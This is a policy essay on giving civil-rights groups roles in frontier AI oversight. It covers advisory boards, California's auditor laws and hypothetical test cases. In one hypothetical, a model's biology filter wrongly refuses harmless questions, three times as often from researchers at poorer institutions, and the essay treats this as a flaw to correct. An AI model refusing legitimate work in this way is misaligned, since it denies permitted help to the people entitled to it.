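Leaving discrimination out of a frontier AI law can be a sensible division of labor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors, and the EEOC handles the case if a power company refuses to hire women. A frontier regulator with a short list of dangers can hire the right specialists, and a company can't satisfy it with a good bias report while neglecting tests for biological risks.

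People with no interest in helping the AI industry have proposed the same division. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November the bipartisan National Governors Association said Washington should oversee risks of national and international scope, while states should keep room to govern how people use AI in fields they already regulate. At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, similarly wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and the states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also opposed the three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

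This division of labor works only if the other regulators do their part, and federal regulators are doing much less than before. The EEOC and other agencies have abandoned disparate impact, the most useful legal ground for challenging biased software. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules. The Justice Department went further by helping xAI challenge Colorado's law, which meant trying to stop a state from doing work that federal agencies had given up.

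Some states have done more to address AI discrimination. California's employment rules have covered automated decision systems since October 2025 and treat an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. New York put its new frontier AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and in 2024 that department told insurers to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination. If the two staffs coordinate, one agency could cover both catastrophic risk and discrimination. Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in November, which may lead to more state enforcement in 2027. Workers in other states may have little protection beyond suing under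 Title VII, if they can find a lawyer to take the case.

Britain and the EU divide responsibility more clearly. In Britain the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, so the AI Security Institute's narrower remit did not make discrimination legal. But in 2025 the commission had about £17 million a year to cover every employer, business and public body in the country, compared with about £66 million for the institute. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, with later deadlines than its rules for general-purpose models. After Grok's images spread, British and EU regulators opened investigations of X in January 2026 under online safety laws.

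Even where these regulators are active, they may not examine the general model itself. California's and Illinois's employment rules apply mainly to employers, and sometimes to the vendors that act for them. If a hundred vendors build on one biased model, a regulator might have to find the same bias a hundred times. The developer could fix it once, but SB 53 and the two laws that copy it don't require the developer to look for it.

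## Roles these groups could hold, tested on hard cases

A civil-rights group with a formal role could look for the bias that frontier laws ignore. What else it could do would depend on its powers, and there are roughly four possibilities:

| Role | What the group can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Whatever the agency or company decides to share | Give its opinion |
| Discrimination auditor | Enough to test for unequal treatment | Report what it finds about discrimination |
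| Full-information overseer | Everything the regulator has, including the results of biological and hacking tests | Question the regulator and the developer, and object publicly |
| Voting member | Depends on the rules, and might be no more than an adviser sees | Help decide whether the developer may release a model |

A right to sue could accompany any of these.

### Advisers: the Homeland Security board and the 2023 summit

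Civil-rights leaders have already served as advisers alongside the heads of frontier developers. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). Thirteen ran companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company. Three led civil-rights or technology-policy groups: Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee and Alexandra Reeve Givens of CDT.

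The board's job was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. It planned to meet quarterly, and its members had no right to inspect a model or delay its release. After the first meeting, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said members had told him that the civil-rights implications of AI "really are part and parcel of safety," as GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* reported.

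In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework it had developed with the board. The framework recommended that developers test their models for both dangerous capabilities and bias, a combination missing from the state frontier laws. The civil-rights members may deserve some credit for that, but President Biden's 2023 order on AI had already stressed both subjects, so the framework might have covered bias without them.

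In January 2025, during President Trump's first week back in office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*. The AI board had existed for about nine months, which was not long enough to see whether anyone followed its advice.

The AI Now Institute had a briefer advisory role at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its executive director, Amba Kak, was one of three civil-society representatives at the summit table. She praised the commitments to test models before release but warned of "the dominance of a handful of private actors," according to the AI Now Institute. Kak could give governments and developers her views directly, but she could not make them act on those views.

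### Auditors: California's SB 813 and AB 1405

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws that will give outside AI auditors official status. One of them, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as "independent verification organizations." The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows nonprofits and universities to be auditors, so a civil-rights group or a research institute could apply. It would need technical experts and would have to manage its conflicts of interest and remain free of control by the companies it assessed.

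An organization with this status may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That condition is a weak safeguard because the company can hire a different assessor next time. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate only after researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying them directly.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the main independence rules are:

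- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own work.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.
- People conducting an audit may not seek a job with the company while they are working on it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward.

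These rules seem designed to exclude auditors who are too close to a company, but the first rule could also exclude the company's opponents. The NAACP, for example, would have trouble showing that it could be objective about xAI while suing it. A group might therefore have to choose between campaigning against a developer and officially auditing it. The group could probably still send matched résumés to a commercial model without registering, since this test does not examine a company's internal controls.

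Neither law specifically covers discrimination. An audit of an employer's controls against biased hiring should still count as a covered audit, because California law forbids employment discrimination. But SB 813 does not require any company to have an audit, and AB 1405 regulates auditors without requiring audits. A separate bill, AB 1018, would require independent audits of systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In July it was still waiting for a vote in the state Senate, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted that no bill requiring independent audits of AI had yet become law in California. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two new laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit."

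SB 813 nearly gave civil society more than this. The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for auditing AI, with one seat for civil society and another for workers. Auditors applying its stricter standards would have had to consider "affected populations" when judging whether a system's level of risk was appropriate. Legislators dropped the commission in August, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The agency must now consult "as appropriate" with any of nine kinds of organization, including civil society. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it doesn't have to invite anyone from a civil-rights group.

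The California Chamber of Commerce reasonably objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough to judge audits in fields as different as health care and cybersecurity. This would have been as true of the civil-society member as of the others. The software trade group BSA also complained that SB 813 did too little to ensure that the designated organizations would be competent and credible.

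National civil-rights organizations seem to have stayed out of the debate. Legislative analysts listed supporters and opponents of SB 813 in July and of AB 1405 in August, and no national civil-rights organization was on either list. The closest were Oakland Privacy, which backed both bills, and TechEquity Action, which backed AB 1405 and wants technology to benefit people equitably. Anthropic also supported AB 1405. The civil-rights groups may have seen little to gain from laws that do not require audits. But if they also stay away from the working groups, auditors and engineers will help the agency decide what counts as expertise in AI risk, and civil-rights groups will have no part in that decision.

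### What the stronger roles might look like

No civil-rights group has full information about a frontier developer or a vote on its releases. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal regulation suggests what full information could mean. Independent evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk reports, get access to its most capable models and receive reasonable answers to their questions. They could publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details. But they would examine only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that speed up AI research, according to the Assembly committee's account of the proposal and of Amodei's essay. A civil-rights group would need the same access without being limited to those four risks.

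If these groups had a vote, the closest comparison would be the boards that approve medical and other research on people. Federal rules require each board to have at least one member with no other connection to the institution doing the research. That member can be outvoted, but a study cannot start until a majority of the members present approve it.

Giving these groups a vote on releasing an AI model would also raise a constitutional problem. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest, partly because it gave government power to private parties. A company could make the same argument against a private group that blocked its model. The group's case would be stronger if its representative were a public official on a government commission like the one SB 813 would have created. But the government may be able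 to dismiss an official it appoints, as it did the members of the Homeland Security board.

### A model that passes the bias tests but helps with a pathogen

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that treats Black and white job applicants alike. Its testers have also found that the model gives novices serious help with growing a dangerous virus.

An adviser would probably not find out. The Homeland Security board met only occasionally and had no right to see test results. If the developer did tell its advisers, they could urge it to wait, and perhaps resign if it refused.

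Even an accurate, favorable report from the discrimination auditor could make things worse, because the developer could advertise that independent experts had checked the model, and many customers would take that to mean it was safe. California's rules only partly prevent this. A registered auditor has to state the scope of its audit and anything within that scope that it did not assess, but biological risks would fall outside the scope of a discrimination audit. AB 1405 also does not require the company to publish the report the auditor gives it. A better rule would require any company that advertises an audit to say, in the same place, which major risks the auditor did not examine.

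The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have made this kind of misunderstanding more harmful. A developer whose model was certified by an approved private body could have used the certificate as a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Each body needed a plan for biological threats, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) pointed out that a body could tailor its plan to one part of the market and still certify models outside it. A body that specialized in hiring software could therefore have certified a model that later helped cause an epidemic, and the certificate might have protected the developer from liability.

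The full-information overseer gives the best protection in this case. It can read the results of the biological test, hire a biologist to interpret them and ask the regulator why the release is going ahead, so it does not have to run the test itself. It can also object publicly without revealing how to grow the virus. This works only if the regulator has the results, and in the United States developers mostly decide what to share with the federal government.

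A voting member could help block the release only if it knew about the danger. If the group saw only the bias results, it would probably vote yes, and the developer could then cite a civil-rights group's approval of a dangerous model. That would be worse than the group having no vote. If the group had full information, its vote would add protection when the regulator was inclined to ignore the test.

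### A safeguard that refuses the wrong people

Now suppose the developer adds a filter to block dangerous questions about biology. Researchers can get an exemption if their university vouches for them, but many small colleges have nobody to do the paperwork. Testers send the model 1,000 harmless questions, half from researchers at wealthy universities and half from those at poorer institutions. The filter refuses 10 of the 500 questions from the wealthy universities (2%) and 30 from the poorer institutions (6%). This gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

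The discrimination auditor could easily miss that the filter refuses researchers at poorer institutions three times as often. If it used the impact ratio, it would compare the shares of questions answered, 94% and 98%, and get 0.96, far above the four-fifths threshold. Working at a poor institution is also not a protected trait, so the auditor might have no authority unless it could show that the refusals fell more heavily on, say, Black researchers.

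Even an auditor who noticed the gap would see only the harmless questions that the filter refused, not the dangerous ones it let through. The auditor might recommend a looser filter, which would help the researchers but could also help someone trying to make a weapon. The full-information overseer could see both error rates and look for a way to reduce one without raising the other, such as having a state university or a professional society vouch for researchers at small colleges.

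This is also the case where a civil-rights group would add most to the oversight of dangerous capabilities. Biosecurity experts would want to know how many attacks the filter stops, but they might not think to compare wrongful refusals by type of institution. A group with long experience of software that treats people unequally would be more likely to ask for that comparison.

An adviser could do well here too. Researchers know when the model has refused them, so a group with contacts at these colleges could collect their complaints and take them to the developer. The group would need no confidential information, and the developer would have good reason to listen, because the fix would be cheap and please customers.

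A vote would be too blunt. The developer could improve the exemptions after release, so there would be little reason to block the whole model over them. If the model was already on sale, a vote to delay the filter would let the model keep answering dangerous questions.

### Time for only one test

Evaluators may have a week with a model before its release, which is enough to test it for bias or for biological risk but not both. One way to choose is to estimate how much harm each test would prevent by coming before the release instead of after it. The numbers here are invented:

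- **Bias.** There is a 20% chance that the model is biased in a way that would wrongly reject 1,000 job applicants a week. A test after release would lead to a fix within six weeks. Testing first would prevent 0.20 × 6,000 = 1,200 wrongful rejections on average.
- **Biology.** There is a 1% chance that the model can give serious help with a pathogen. If it can, there is one chance in 1,000 that someone will use it to kill a million people before a later test reveals the danger. Testing first would prevent 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10 deaths on average.

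Most people would choose to prevent the ten deaths. But if the chance of an attack were one in 100,000, the average would fall to 0.1 deaths, and the bias test would look more valuable. Nobody knows this chance to within a factor of 100, so the calculation can't settle the question.

A developer can correct bias in an update, and outsiders can test for it after release with ordinary paid access. But nobody can undo an epidemic, and a developer can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) after publishing them. The evaluators should therefore test for biological risk before release and for bias soon afterward, before employers start using the model to reject people. The bias test needs a firm deadline because a later update doesn't undo the harm to someone who has already lost a job.

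A discrimination auditor works well in this case if it brings its own staff, because the other evaluators can then concentrate on biology. It works badly if the law provides for no other overseer, or if both teams need the same computing power. The conflict would not arise under Amodei's proposal, but only because it would not require evaluators to test for bias.

Neither an adviser nor a full-information overseer could create more time, though the overseer could find out why there was so little. Usually the developer sets the release date. A voting member has the most influence because it can refuse to approve the model until the evaluators have done both tests. The drawback is delay, which could become severe if several members each insisted on a favorite test. A law could avoid this by fixing the testing period and the list of tests in advance.

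### An offer to fix the bias

Finally, suppose a civil-rights group threatens to oppose a release, and the developer offers to fix the bias the group has found. If bias was the group's only objection, it should take the offer. Fair-housing groups accepted a similar deal from Facebook in 2019, and many people benefited. The decision is difficult if the group also knows that the developer skipped a biological test, and the developer expects it to keep quiet about that in return.

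An adviser has little to bargain with except its public support. It can accept the fixes and keep criticizing the company, much as Kak combined praise with a warning in 2023. The main risk is that it will soften its criticism to keep its invitation, which the developer gives up nothing by offering.

An official auditor should refuse any bargain. Promising to support the release would surely impair its objectivity under AB 1405, and it could not later audit fixes it had helped to design. It can instead report the bias and let the developer respond. This would work well, but the group would have to give up its threat, which for many campaigning groups is the best way to get anything fixed.

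The full-information overseer can check whether the developer made the fixes, and it has no excuse for not knowing about the skipped test. But because it has seen the files, its silence would also help the developer more than an adviser's would.

The voting member is the most exposed, because its vote could hold up a product worth billions of dollars, which gives the developer a strong reason to offer it something. The group's leaders might accept without being corrupt, believing that fairer hiring for their constituents is worth a small risk of an epidemic. But those constituents would share the risk with everyone else, and probably nobody would have asked them, just as nobody asked most of the parents in Derrick Bell's school cases.

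Banning such bargains would be a mistake, since Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to negotiate with companies. Separate votes on each risk would protect better. If a civil-rights group voted on discrimination and a different body voted on biological risk, the developer could not use a concession on one to win approval on the other. The group should also have to publish any agreement before it votes, so that its members have time to object and change its mind.
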